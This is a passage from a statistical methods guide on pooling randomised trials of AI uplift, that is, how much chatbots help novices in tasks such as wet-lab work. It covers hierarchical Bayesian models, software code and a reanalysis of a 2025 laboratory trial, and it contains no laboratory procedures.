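|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 (0.8) | 0.72 | 0.72 (0.50) |
| 2 | 0.1 (0.4) | 0.39 | 0.27 (0.34) |
| 3 | 0.9 (0.6) | 0.59 | 0.69 (0.44) |
| 4 | 0.4 (0.5) | 0.50 | 0.47 (0.40) |

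The standard deviations in the last column include the uncertainty in μ, which adds λᵢ² × 0.37² to the variance (1 − λᵢ)sᵢ². The first and third trials looked clearly different before pooling, with odds ratios of 3.3 and 2.5, but afterwards both are close to 2. Much of the first trial's lead came from a noisy estimate, which the formula discounts.

For a trial that nobody has run yet, the best guess is the average, 0.54. Two uncertainties apply to it: we don't know μ exactly, and the new trial's true effect will differ from μ. The standard deviation of the new-setting effect is therefore

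√(0.37² + 0.5²) = 0.62

### Three different answers

The same calculation has produced an average effect, an effect for each trial and a prediction for a new setting. Converted to odds ratios, with τ still at 0.5, they are:

| Output | Question it answers | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect, μ | What is the typical effect in trials like these? | 1.7 (0.8 to 3.6) |
| True effect in the first trial, θ₁ | How much did AI help in that trial? | 2.1 (0.8 to 5.5) |
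| New-setting effect | How much would AI help in another trial of this kind? | 1.7 (0.5 to 5.8) |

Many meta-analyses report only the average effect. Higgins and colleagues argue that this is often misleading, and that the prediction for a new study may be the most relevant result. They compare a real set of eight consistent medical trials with an artificial set of 80 studies whose effects vary widely. A doctor would draw very different conclusions from the two sets, yet they have the same average and standard error, because the second has enough studies to offset the variation among them.

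More trials make the estimate of the average effect more precise, but they don't reduce the variation between settings. With 100 trials like the four above, the standard error of μ would drop to about 0.07, while the standard deviation for a new setting would still be about 0.51. A developer who wants to predict AI's effect in a setting no trial has covered needs the wider interval.

Higgins and colleagues also give a real example, with 14 studies of how well people with eating disorders switch between tasks. The average deficit was 0.36 standard deviations, with a 95% credible interval from 0.18 to 0.55. The interval for the true effect in a new study was wider, from −0.12 to 0.84. The average was almost certainly above zero, but the true effect in a new study could plausibly be below zero.

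That prediction assumes that true effects follow a bell curve, which a handful of trials can't test. When Higgins and colleagues used a distribution with heavier tails, the interval for a new study widened only slightly, to between −0.16 and 0.89. The prediction also applies only to studies similar enough to be exchangeable with the old ones, so an interval from trials of last year's chatbots may not cover the effect of a much more capable agent.

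### Why a single value for τ is not enough

The hand calculation used τ = 0.5, but in practice the analyst has to estimate τ from the trials. A common classical method uses a statistic called Q, the sum of the squared distances between the results and their average, each multiplied by the trial's weight under τ = 0. If the true effects were identical, Q would average k − 1, or 3 for four trials. Here Q is 2.2, which is below 3, so the method sets τ to exactly zero and gives the average of 0.45 with a standard error of 0.26.

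Four small trials can't justify that much confidence. Averaged over the possible values of μ, the four results are only about 1.5 times as probable if τ is 0 as if τ is 0.5. Röver cites a survey of medical meta-analyses from the Cochrane Collaboration in which 57% of the estimates of between-study variation were zero, and describes later work suggesting that analysts often underestimate or miss such variation. An analyst who treats a zero estimate as though τ were known to be zero gets intervals that are too narrow.

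Higgins and colleagues proposed a simple classical interval for a new study, but it also relies on a single estimate of τ. Its validity depends heavily on a large-sample approximation, as Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2018) point out in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*, but collections of uplift trials are small.

A Bayesian analysis repeats the hand calculation for every possible τ and averages the answers, giving more weight to values of τ that fit the data and the prior better. With a common prior that favours values of τ below about 1, the four trials give an average effect of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.33. The first trial's estimate shrinks to about 0.60, and the standard deviation for a new setting is about 0.51. All of these lie between the answers for τ = 0 and τ = 0.5.

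With so few trials, the prior for τ considerably affects these answers. Even with the 14 studies of task switching, the 95% interval for τ ran from almost zero to 0.44. For two to four studies, Higgins and colleagues advise first considering whether showing the individual results would be more informative than pooling them. If the analyst does pool, they recommend using outside information about τ and warn against assuming by default that it is zero.

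### The version for success counts

The model so far assumes that each log odds ratio has a bell-shaped error of known size. Both parts of that assumption fail when few people succeed. The alternative is to model the number of successes in each arm directly:

rᵢⱼ ~ Binomial(nᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ)

logit(pᵢⱼ) = αᵢ + θᵢxᵢⱼ

θᵢ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Here rᵢⱼ is the number of successes among the nᵢⱼ people in arm j of trial i, and pᵢⱼ is the true success rate in that arm. The logit is the log of the odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. The indicator xᵢⱼ is +½ for the AI arm and −½ for the control arm, so the log odds in the two arms differ by θᵢ. The trial's baseline, αᵢ, is the midpoint of the log odds in its two arms. The third line, the shrinkage and the three outputs are the same as before.

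Günhan, Röver and Friede (2018) use this form in *Meta-analysis of few studies involving rare events*. They give each trial a separate baseline because pooling the baselines could undermine the randomisation. The model then compares people who have AI with controls from the same trial only, so differences in task difficulty between trials can't be mistaken for an effect of AI.

#### Why counts are better when successes are few

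One problem with the simpler model is that the standard error comes from the same counts as the effect. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 10% to 20%, and two trials each have 50 people per arm. In both trials, ten people succeed with AI. By chance, two controls succeed in the first trial and eight in the second. The odds ratios are 6.0 and 1.3, with standard errors of 0.80 and 0.52 on the log scale. If τ is zero, the second trial gets more than twice the weight of the first, although they have the same design and size. The weighting systematically favours trials in which the controls happened to do well, and so tends to understate uplift.

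Correcting zero counts is also arbitrary. If three of 25 people succeed with AI and none of 25 succeed without it, adding 0.5 to every count gives an odds ratio of 7.9, but adding 0.1 gives 35. The binomial model needs no correction. In that model, the zero is evidence of a low rate, because an arm of 25 people has a 60% chance of no successes if the true rate is 2%, but only 7% if it is 10%.

Simulations support the count-based approach. In *A beta-binomial model respecting randomization*, Mathes, Schulz and Kuss (2026) simulated thousands of meta-analyses in which 1%, 2% or 5% of controls had the outcome. They compared a standard method that adds to zero counts with three versions of the beta-binomial model, a related model for counts. The standard method was the most biased and had very low power, even though the simulated data came from the type of model it assumes. In a real collection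 of 60 heart-surgery trials, it dropped the 35 trials with no events in either arm.

Using the counts doesn't make up for sparse data. Every method Mathes and colleagues tried had low power when the artificial meta-analyses contained only about three studies. If no control participant succeeds in any trial, the data alone can't put an upper limit on the odds ratio, and the analyst needs at least a weak prior on the average effect. Günhan and colleagues found that such a prior reduced bias and shortened the intervals in simulations with two to five studies.

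Uplift trials should use the binomial version by default wherever counts are available, because tasks that model serious threats have low success rates. When every arm has a few dozen successes and failures, the two versions usually give almost the same answer. An analyst can also combine them, using counts for some trials and converted plan scores for others, with the same μ and τ for both.

The binomial distribution assumes independent outcomes, so if each person answers many questions, the analyst should add terms for how people differ in general ability and in how much they gain from AI.

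### Fitting the model in software

Stan is a widely used program for Bayesian analysis. Stan's *Measurement Error and Meta-Analysis*, a chapter of its user guide, gives code for the two-level model that closely follows the mathematics:

```
theta ~ normal(mu, tau);
y ~ normal(theta, s);
mu ~ normal(0, 10);
tau ~ normal(0, 0.5);
```

The first two lines are the two levels, and the last two are priors. The prior for τ is the one used for the averaged results above, and it replaces the much wider one in the guide. Stan's `normal` takes a standard deviation as its second number, whereas the equations above use a variance. The program must declare that `tau` is positive, so that Stan uses only the positive half of the prior's bell curve.

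Many analysts prefer brms, a package for the statistical language R that turns a short formula into a Stan program. The normal and binomial versions are

```
y | se(s) ~ 1 + (1 | study)

successes | trials(n) ~ 0 + study + ai + (0 + ai | study)
```

In the first formula, `1` is the average effect and `(1 | study)` lets the effect vary between studies. The second formula needs one row of data per arm and the setting `family = binomial(link = "logit")`. In this formula, `trials(n)` gives the number of people in the arm, `study` gives each study its own baseline, and `ai` is the indicator coded +½ or −½. The last term lets the effect of AI vary between studies.

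NIBR's *Meta-analysis to estimate treatment effects*, a guide from the research arm of the drug company Novartis, works through similar formulas with real trials. In the output for the normal version, τ appears as `sd(Intercept)`. A beginner could easily mistake the separate `sigma` line for τ, but `sigma` is always zero in this model. To get the new-setting effect, the guide uses brms to predict the result for a study that isn't in the data, drawing that study's effect from the fitted bell curve.

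Stan uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to take thousands of draws from the posterior. Each draw is a set of values for μ, τ and every trial's θᵢ, and values with a higher posterior probability turn up more often. The analyst summarises the draws of μ to get the average effect and its interval, and does the same for each θᵢ. To predict the effect in a new setting, the analyst generates one new effect from Normal(μ, τ²) for each draw, using that draw's μ and τ. The spread of these new effects includes the uncertainty about τ.

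Very small values of τ force all the θᵢ close to μ, so the program has to take tiny steps and can have trouble exploring the model. The usual remedy is to write θᵢ as μ + τzᵢ, where zᵢ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This makes the model easier to explore without changing it mathematically, and brms does it automatically. The analyst still has to check that the separate runs, or chains, agree before using the results.

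The normal version does not need random draws. Once the θᵢ have been averaged out, only two unknowns remain, so Röver's package bayesmeta calculates the posterior almost exactly in a fraction of a second. That speed makes it easy to see how the answer changes with a different prior.

### From eight schools to AI evaluation

The standard teaching example for this model comes from Rubin's *Estimation in Parallel Randomized Experiments* (1981). Eight American schools each ran a randomised experiment on coaching for the SAT, a college admissions test. Florida State University's *The 8 Schools Problem* reproduces the data. The estimated gains ranged from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors between 9 and 18.

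The school with the largest gain had an estimate of 28.4 points and a standard error of 14.9. Taken alone, this result suggests an even chance that the true gain was above 28 points, which is hard to believe given the other seven schools. Assuming one true effect for all eight gives a gain of 7.9 points, which is also hard to believe, because the schools ran separate programmes. Partial pooling gives an answer in between. If τ is 5 points, for example, the estimate for the top school shrinks to about 10. Rubin wanted a better estimate for the school with the largest observed effect, and an analyst has the same problem when one AI system has the largest estimated uplift.

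Uplift trials meet the model's assumptions less well than the eight schools data do. According to the textbook passage in *Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling*, there was no prior reason to expect any of the eight programmes to work better than another, but uplift trials often involve models of obviously different ability. Each school also had more than thirty students, enough to treat the standard errors as known. An uplift trial with three successes has a poorly known standard error however many people took part.

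In *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024) later applied a similar hierarchical model to benchmark scores, using the numbers of correct answers on a set of image tasks. In a simulated example, their model correctly identified the better of two AI systems, while a method without priors gave an inconclusive result. But the one task on which the systems differed had only 200 questions, and their priors already favoured the better system with as much weight as 4,000 questions, so the example mainly shows how easily a strong prior can settle a close comparison.

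The following year, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, released *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), a general framework and software package. It fits binomial models with partial pooling and is intended particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Merging all the answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance lies midway between the two domains.

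*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper that also uses the HiBayES package, describes hierarchical models as still largely absent from AI evaluation. Pilditch (2026), at the institute, has since used partial pooling in *Knowing When to Stop* to end automated tests once the estimates are precise enough. This cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% across nine test settings.

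All of this work measures what AI systems do by themselves. The HiBayES demonstrations pool success rates, but an uplift analysis has to pool differences between randomised arms, so it needs a baseline for each trial and a varying effect of AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* announcement suggests that the framework might eventually predict the results of human uplift studies from automated benchmarks. That would need another model linking benchmark results to uplift results, fitted to AI systems that have been tested both ways.

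The HiBayES paper's test for equal performance is unsafe for small trials. Luettgau and colleagues propose treating two AI systems as performing equally well if the credible interval for one lies entirely inside the interval for the other. In the four-trial example, the third trial's own interval on the log odds scale (−0.28 to 2.08) lies inside the first trial's (−0.37 to 2.77), so their effects would count as equivalent. But the difference between them has a standard error of 1.0, so one odds ratio could be nearly ten times the other. The analyst should instead calculate the difference in every posterior draw and check whether nearly all the differences are too small to matter.

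## A published case: one laboratory trial pooled over five tasks

The Bayesian hierarchical model in the Hong trial pools five tasks within one trial, using the same method that would pool several trials. In the raw data for the main result, slightly fewer people finished the main sequence of tasks with AI than without it, but the model estimates that AI raised the chance of finishing.

### What the trial found

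The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June 26 to August 22, 2025. The 153 novices could attend 39 four-hour sessions and attended 37 on average. Everyone took a four-hour course on using LLMs before the researchers assigned them to an arm. Participants in the AI arm could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

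The main outcome was success at all three "core" tasks. The researchers planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference that a trial with 75 people per arm would detect with 90% power in a one-sided test. The actual rates were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic, with median forecasts of 12% without AI and 27% with it, as Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

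| Task | With AI (of 77) | Internet only (of 76) | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 63 | 59 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 1.30 |
| Cell culture (core) | 53 | 42 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 1.79 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 12 | 14 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.82 |
| Virus production (core) | 14 | 9 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 1.65 |
| RNA measurement | 8 | 5 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 1.65 |
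| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.78 |

The main result depends on only nine people who finished. In Active Site's plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the researchers acknowledge that one or two lucky participants can change it substantially. If two more people in the AI arm had finished, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. The five separate tasks produced 279 successes, so they provide much more information, but about less demanding achievements.

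### The four candidate models

The researchers fitted four Bayesian models to the task results. Two used only the number of successes in each arm for each task. The other two used each participant's result on each task and included a term for that person's general skill. Within each pair, one model estimated every task separately and the other partially pooled the tasks.

The model they chose has both the skill term and the pooling. For participant j and task t, its structure is

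yⱼₜ ~ Bernoulli(pⱼₜ)

logit(pⱼₜ) = αₜ + uⱼ + θₜxⱼ

θₜ ~ Normal(μ, τ²), uⱼ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

Here yⱼₜ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a Bernoulli distribution describes a single toss of a coin that lands heads with probability pⱼₜ. αₜ is how easy the task is, uⱼ is the participant's skill, and θₜ is the effect of AI on that task. The indicator xⱼ shows which arm the participant was in. μ and τ have the same roles as in the last section, except that τ now measures how much the effect varies between tasks instead of between studies.

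The model needs the skill term because the same people attempted all five tasks, so the results are not independent. Participants clearly varied in ability, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on a reasoning test at the end of the trial had about 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture.

#### Choosing between them

The researchers compared the models using leave-one-out cross-validation. This method removes one outcome from the data, predicts it from the others, and records the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed outcome. It repeats this for every outcome and adds up the logarithms, so a score closer to zero is better. In practice, software approximates the result without refitting the model each time.

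With 153 people and five tasks there are 765 outcomes. Dividing each score by 765 and undoing the logarithm gives the probability that the model typically assigned to the true outcome:

| Model | Score | Typical probability of the true outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Skill term, tasks pooled | −309.0 | 66.8% |
| Skill term, tasks separate | −310.8 | 66.6% |
| No skill term, tasks pooled | −362.7 | 62.2% |
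| No skill term, tasks separate | −364.9 | 62.1% |

In cross-validation, the skill term clearly improves the predictions, but pooling the tasks makes almost no difference, so the data give hardly any reason to prefer pooled tasks to separate ones. An analyst can still defend pooling because the tasks use related skills and the same AI systems.

The method also removes only one person's result on one task at a time, so the model is still fitted to that person's other results and to everyone else's results on the same task. Predicting the effect of AI on a new task is much harder, and the method doesn't test it. Removing a whole task at a time would test it directly, but would give only five predictions to check.

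#### The results

The researchers used the chosen model to simulate results for each participant and task, then calculated risk ratios. The risk ratio was 1.32 for the core sequence (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35) and 1.42 for an unseen task of the same general kind (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the unseen task, the probability that AI gives some benefit was 85.5%.

The upper limit of 2.62 happens to match the upper limit for the raw main result, but the two intervals describe different quantities. Active Site also gives a range of "0.69x and 2.4x" straight after the raw completion rates, which could confuse readers because that range comes from the model. The interval from the raw completion counts is 0.24 to 2.62, about twice as wide on the log scale. Without a model, a trial would need nearly four times as many participants to narrow its interval that much.

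Because a risk ratio depends on the baseline success rate, the figure of 1.42 also involves an assumption about how hard future tasks will be.

The researchers describe the priors in their methods section only as weakly informative, meaning that the priors gently discourage implausible values. Anyone who reuses the model should take the exact settings from its public code and try alternatives, because five tasks provide little information about τ.

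### Why the pooled estimate points the other way

Cloning was the only task on which the AI arm did worse, and shrinkage pulls that result towards the others. The five odds ratios differ no more than we would expect by chance. Their Q statistic is 2.3, which would average 4 if the true effects were identical. If τ is 0.3, the hand calculation from the last section gives an average odds ratio of 1.39 and moves the estimate for cloning from 0.82 to 1.17. This calculation ignores that the same people did every task, so it illustrates the direction of the change but doesn't reproduce the published model.

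Even without shrinkage, the separate tasks would favour AI. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so anyone who succeeded at both cloning and virus production had completed the core sequence. If success at those two tasks were independent, about 2.2 people in the AI arm and 1.7 in the control arm would have managed both, a risk ratio of 1.30.

Four people in the AI arm and five in the control arm succeeded at both virus production and cloning. Both numbers are higher than expected because skilled people tend to succeed at both tasks, which the skill term is meant to capture. The overlap was greater in the control arm, where five of the nine people who succeeded at virus production also succeeded at cloning, compared with four of the 14 in the AI arm. But if the true overlap were the same in both arms, a difference at least this large would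 occur by chance nearly 40% of the time.

The model assumes that skill works the same way in both arms, so it treats most of this difference as noise. That is a reasonable reading of nine people's results, but it could be wrong. AI might help more people through individual tasks without helping more of them through the whole sequence. The model would then overstate the benefit for the core sequence, which is closer to what a real project would require.

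Some of the trial's other results fit this less favourable reading. Active Site reports that the AI arm did better at 16 of 17 intermediate steps, all but the last step of cloning. A separate model of participants' progress put the probability that AI helped them get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. These results are good evidence that AI helped people make progress, but weaker evidence that it helped them finish. The 16 steps aren't independent successes, since anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Ten people in each arm reached an intermediate milestone for virus production that the researchers defined separately.

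### How far the result reaches

The pooled estimate is a reason not to read the raw ratio of 0.79 as evidence that AI did harm. It doesn't establish that AI helped, because the interval includes a reduction of about 30% in the success rate as well as a doubling.

The researchers wrote their main analysis plan before they knew which participants were in which arm, but they added the four Bayesian models afterwards. They chose among these models by predictive accuracy and published a chart of the estimates from all four, which left them less room to pick a favourable answer. They still made many decisions after seeing the results, including whether to build the models at all. A new trial that specified the same model in advance would provide stronger evidence.

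"Unseen task" here means only another task for similar novices in the same laboratory, with the same AI systems and about the same amount of time. The participants were mostly science students from the Boston area, and the laboratory provided all the equipment. If something about this group or place made AI unusually helpful or unhelpful, it would affect all five tasks, and pooling them would hide the problem. The results for individual tasks also depend on who reached them and when, because people who never succeeded at cell culture could not attempt virus production, and the researchers released some tasks later than others.

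### The 2026 reanalysis

Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND looked at why AI helped so little with cloning. Before the hands-on work, participants had to choose their materials and a method on a computer, which is a task a chatbot should be good at.

In the original coding, 60 of the 77 people in the AI arm requested materials and 56 of those requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. The 21% success rate among those who chose correctly suggests that most people failed because they lacked practical skill.

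But the participants' notebooks show that many people had requested several options, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues recoded each person by what they used in their last attempt, and found that 27 had used the wrong materials and four more had used the wrong method. Only 29 people, not 56, had reached the hands-on step with a choice that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

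The true success rate for hands-on work could be lower than 41%, because people who chose correctly may have been more capable in general, and those who chose wrongly might have failed at the hands-on work anyway. Still, bad advice was clearly part of the problem. Joe Torres, who helped run the trial, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

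The recoding leaves every risk ratio in the trial unchanged, because 12 people still completed the task with AI and 14 without it. It covers only the AI arm, so it can't provide a corrected estimate of uplift, but it matters for predictions about newer AI. A better model can remove mistakes in the advice, while practical skill will improve slowly, if at all, after its release. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle poorly written questions much better than the 2025 models did.

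Suppose better advice had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable choice, and 41% of them had then succeeded. About 25 of the 77 people in the AI arm (32%) would have completed the task, and the risk ratio for cloning would have been roughly 1.75 instead of 0.85. If the 31 people who had chosen wrongly were only half as likely to succeed at the bench as the others, the ratio would have been roughly 1.30. The ratios of 1.75 and 1.30 are hypothetical, and only a new trial with people can measure how much novices gain from the newer models.

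### Using the estimate today

The estimates of 1.32 and 1.42 describe novices using the chatbots of mid-2025. Participants got access to GPT-5 only on August 7, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week. The credible intervals account for chance and differences between tasks, but not for progress in AI, so 2.62 is not an upper limit on the uplift from a late-2026 model. The reanalysis gives a specific reason to expect newer models to help more.

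The trial may also have understated what the 2025 models could do. Luca Righetti, one of its authors, makes this point in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI well, and 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a chatbot diagnose a problem. However, participants who used the chatbots more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. The wide interval for that comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from better use.

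Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the automated tests that developers can run on every model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, but he writes in the METR post that skilled staff are a bigger constraint than money. Even on his schedule, the latest trial would usually be several months behind the newest models, and a safety decision would still depend on extrapolation.

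An analyst who adds this trial to a larger pool should use the original success counts, not the published ratio of 1.42. That ratio already reflects a prior and shrinkage, so entering it as data would apply both twice. The analyst should also model the five tasks as parts of one trial, with a term for each participant's skill. Treating them as separate trials would count the same 153 people five times and make the pooled interval too narrow.

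As with the Scale AI and SecureBio study, the analyst can't attribute the result to one model family, because participants moved freely between chatbots. OpenAI's models produced about 42% of the tokens, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%. Comparing the success of participants who preferred different chatbots would lose the protection of random assignment, because participants chose which ones to use.

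## Estimating model families and tool conditions together

Developers usually need the effect of one setup, such as their newest model with a search tool, rather than the average effect of AI across all trials, and often no trial has tested that setup. The basic partial-pooling model can't estimate the effect of a particular setup because it treats all differences between trials as random variation. A joint model attributes some of those differences to the AI model family, the version and the tools. An analyst can then estimate the effect of any setup, including an untested one, by adding up the contributions of its family, version and tools.

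### The joint model

For one AI arm in one study, the joint model writes the true log odds ratio as a sum:

θ = μ + F + V + T + I + S

- μ is the average effect of AI over all families and tools.
- F is how far the model family lies above or below that average.
- V is how far the version lies above or below its family.
- T is the effect of the tool condition, measured from the average tool condition.
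- I is the family-by-tool interaction, meaning the extra effect of this family with these tools beyond what F and T add separately.
- S is whatever remains particular to the study.

Every term except μ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and its own standard deviation. The standard deviation of S is the τ of the basic model, and it should now be smaller because the other terms explain part of the variation.

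Separate standard deviations let the analyst borrow different amounts of information at each level. If versions within a family differ little, the estimate for a new version will be close to the family's average. Larger differences make the family's past results less useful for predicting its next version. For a version from a new family, the estimate is the overall average, with a wide interval.

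Most analysts will have only a few model families, so they can't estimate the standard deviation between families well. Even if we knew the effects of three families exactly, the 95% confidence interval for that standard deviation would run from about half the observed value to more than six times it. The prior therefore has a large influence on the estimate.

In brms, the binomial version of the joint model is

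```
successes | trials(n) ~ 0 + study + ai
    + (0 + ai | family) + (0 + ai | version)
    + (0 + ai | tool) + (0 + ai | family:tool)
    + (0 + ai | study)
```

The indicator `ai` must now be 1 for AI arms and 0 for controls. The earlier coding of +½ and −½ suits two-arm trials, but a control group shared by several AI arms belongs to no model family. Coding controls as 0 removes all the AI terms for them.

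### A grid with five tested cells

Suppose there are three model families and three tool conditions: a chat window, search, and an agent that can run software. Five trials have each compared one combination of family and tool condition with the internet alone. Each trial's log odds ratio has a standard error of 0.4.

| | Chat | Search | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 0.4 | 0.9 | – |
| Family B | 0.7 | – | 1.6 |
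| Family C | 0.2 | – | – |

The agent raised B's result by 1.6 − 0.7 = 0.9, so adding 0.9 to C's chat result gives a rough estimate of 1.1 for C with the agent. This assumes that the agent helps both families equally.

The joint model combines all such comparisons and shrinks them. In this example, the standard deviations are 0.4 for families, 0.5 for tools, 0.3 for interactions and 0.2 for studies. The prior for μ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each family has only one version, so the example merges F and V.

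| Combination | Trial result | Estimate (standard deviation) | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, chat | 0.4 | 0.46 (0.36) | 1.6 (0.8 to 3.2) |
| A, search | 0.9 | 0.83 (0.39) | 2.3 (1.1 to 4.9) |
| B, chat | 0.7 | 0.69 (0.36) | 2.0 (1.0 to 4.0) |
| B, agent | 1.6 | 1.35 (0.39) | 3.8 (1.8 to 8.2) |
| C, chat | 0.2 | 0.33 (0.37) | 1.4 (0.7 to 2.9) |
| A, agent | none | 1.03 (0.60) | 2.8 (0.9 to 9.0) |
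| B, search | none | 1.00 (0.60) | 2.7 (0.8 to 8.8) |
| C, search | none | 0.69 (0.63) | 2.0 (0.6 to 6.9) |
| C, agent | none | 0.92 (0.63) | 2.5 (0.7 to 8.6) |

Each of the first five estimates rests mainly on a trial of that combination. The other four are inferred from trials of other combinations. The estimate for C with the agent uses C's chat trial to estimate the family's effect and B's agent trial to estimate the tool's effect. It is lower than 1.1 because only one trial tested the agent, and the joint model attributes part of that trial's high result to chance.

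The data provide no information about the interaction in an untested cell. For C with the agent, the interaction's prior and posterior both have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. Even for B with the agent, which has a trial, the standard deviation falls only from 0.30 to 0.28. With one trial per cell, the data can't distinguish an interaction from a peculiarity of the study, so the joint model divides any leftover effect between them in the ratio of their prior variances, here 0.09 to 0.04. Separating them requires at least two studies of the same combination.

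Raising the prior standard deviation of the interactions from 0.3 to 1.0 changes the odds ratio for C with the agent to 2.0, with an interval from 0.2 to 23. Anyone who reports an estimate for an untested combination should therefore also report the interaction prior.

### The medical methods behind it

Medical statisticians developed the parts of this model to compare many treatments when few trials compare them directly. Network meta-analysis treats each treatment as a point and each trial as a link between the treatments it compares. If one trial compares model A with the internet alone and another compares model B with the internet alone, the difference between the two effects is an indirect comparison of A and B. With log odds ratios of 0.9 (standard error 0.4) and 0.4 (standard error 0.3), the difference is 0.5 and its standard error is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5. The method requires consistency,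 which means indirect comparisons estimate the same difference as a head-to-head trial would, so "internet alone" must mean much the same thing in both trials.

#### Drug classes as model families

*Network Meta-Analysis with Class Effects* (Perren, Pedder and colleagues, 2025) adds a level for classes of similar drugs. Each drug's effect follows a normal distribution around its class average, just as model versions vary around their family average. The paper applies the method to 101 social anxiety trials covering 41 treatments in 17 classes.

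Without classes, the estimated effect of the drug levetiracetam was −0.86 standard deviations of symptoms, with a 95% credible interval from −1.82 to 0.11. With classes, the estimate was −0.79, and the interval, from −1.46 to −0.13, no longer included zero. Adding classes narrowed the interval by almost a third without any new trials of levetiracetam, which would otherwise take about twice as much data.

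That gain depends on the assumed variation within classes. A class with one treatment provides no information about that variation, and a class with two or three provides little. Perren and colleagues used an informative prior centred on 0.33 and made some classes share a standard deviation. An analyst of uplift trials will usually have to assume that the standard deviation between versions is the same in every family. Grouping treatments into classes can also make an estimate less precise if the class average is very uncertain.

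The reference treatment stays outside the classes in this model. For uplift trials, the reference should be the internet-only condition.

#### Treatment parts as tools

Component network meta-analysis divides each treatment into parts and estimates an effect for each part. *Network meta‐analysis of multicomponent interventions* (Rücker, Petropoulou and Schwarzer, 2019) explains the additive version, in which a trial of A+B against A estimates the effect of B because A cancels out. In the same way, a trial comparing the same chatbot with and without search estimates the effect of search. Such a trial doesn't need a control group without AI, so an analyst who wants to include it must write inclusion rules that don't require one.

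The same division can separate content from delivery. *Digital and hybrid interventions for subacute and chronic low back pain*, a November 2026 analysis, codes an exercise app combined with face-to-face teaching as digital exercise plus in-person education.

Effects may not be additive, so analysts can add interaction terms, but estimating these takes a lot of data. Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian models for aggregate and individual patient data component network meta‐analysis*, studied 60 trials of psychological therapies for panic disorder, which used various combinations of 12 components. They found only weak evidence of interactions. In one comparison of two therapy packages, the odds ratio was 1.60 (0.29 to 9.78) in the additive model and 0.90 (0.05 to 9.52) in one that allowed interactions. A pool of ten uplift trials will provide much less information about interactions.

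With fewer results, a regression can also more easily overstate how much its predictors explain. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) fitted the LLM, the conversation design and the subject area together to 12 effect sizes, and the three accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. In an ordinary regression on 12 results, six predictors unrelated to the outcome would still account for about 55% of the variation on average. A high percentage from so few results is therefore weak evidence that the model includes the right factors.

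### When the effects cannot be separated

An effect is identifiable if enough data would determine its value. Software can still produce an estimate for an effect that isn't identifiable, because the prior supplies the information missing from the data. In a second analysis by Efthimiou and colleagues, of internet therapies for depression, every trial gave drug therapy either to all its arms or to none. The estimated effect of drug therapy was 0.11 points, with a 95% interval from −62 to 62, on a scale from 0 to 27. The very wide prior made the interval wide enough to warn readers of the problem. A narrower prior would have produced a plausible-looking interval, even though the data would have been no more informative about the effect.

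#### Participants free to use every model

In some trials, such as the one by Scale AI and SecureBio, participants with AI could choose among several developers' models. Suppose participants in one arm send half their messages to family A and half to family B, and the arm's log odds ratio is 0.8. If each family contributes in proportion to its messages, any pair of family effects that averages 0.8 fits this result equally well, including 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B, or the reverse. Adding participants would make the estimate of the average more precise but would not separate the two effects.

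The analyst should code this arm as a separate condition, "free choice of leading models". Its data can still help estimate μ and the tool effects. People who can switch between models may also do better than they would with any single model, because they can check one model's answer against another's.

#### Tools that come with one model

Suppose only family C has an agent, and every trial of C uses it. The data then determine only the total effect of C and the agent. If this total is above average, the joint model divides the surplus in proportion to the prior variances. With the standard deviations from the grid, the variances are 0.16 for the family, 0.25 for the tool and 0.09 for the interaction, so 32% of the surplus is assigned to the family, 50% to the tool and 18% to the interaction. A larger trial would not change these shares.

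The combined estimate for C with its agent is still valid, and it may be all the developer needs. The estimates for C in a chat window and for the agent with another family depend on how the effect is split between family and tool. To check whether the data determine that split, the analyst can swap the two prior standard deviations and refit the model. If the estimated effect moves from the family to the tool, the data did not determine the split.

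#### One family per study

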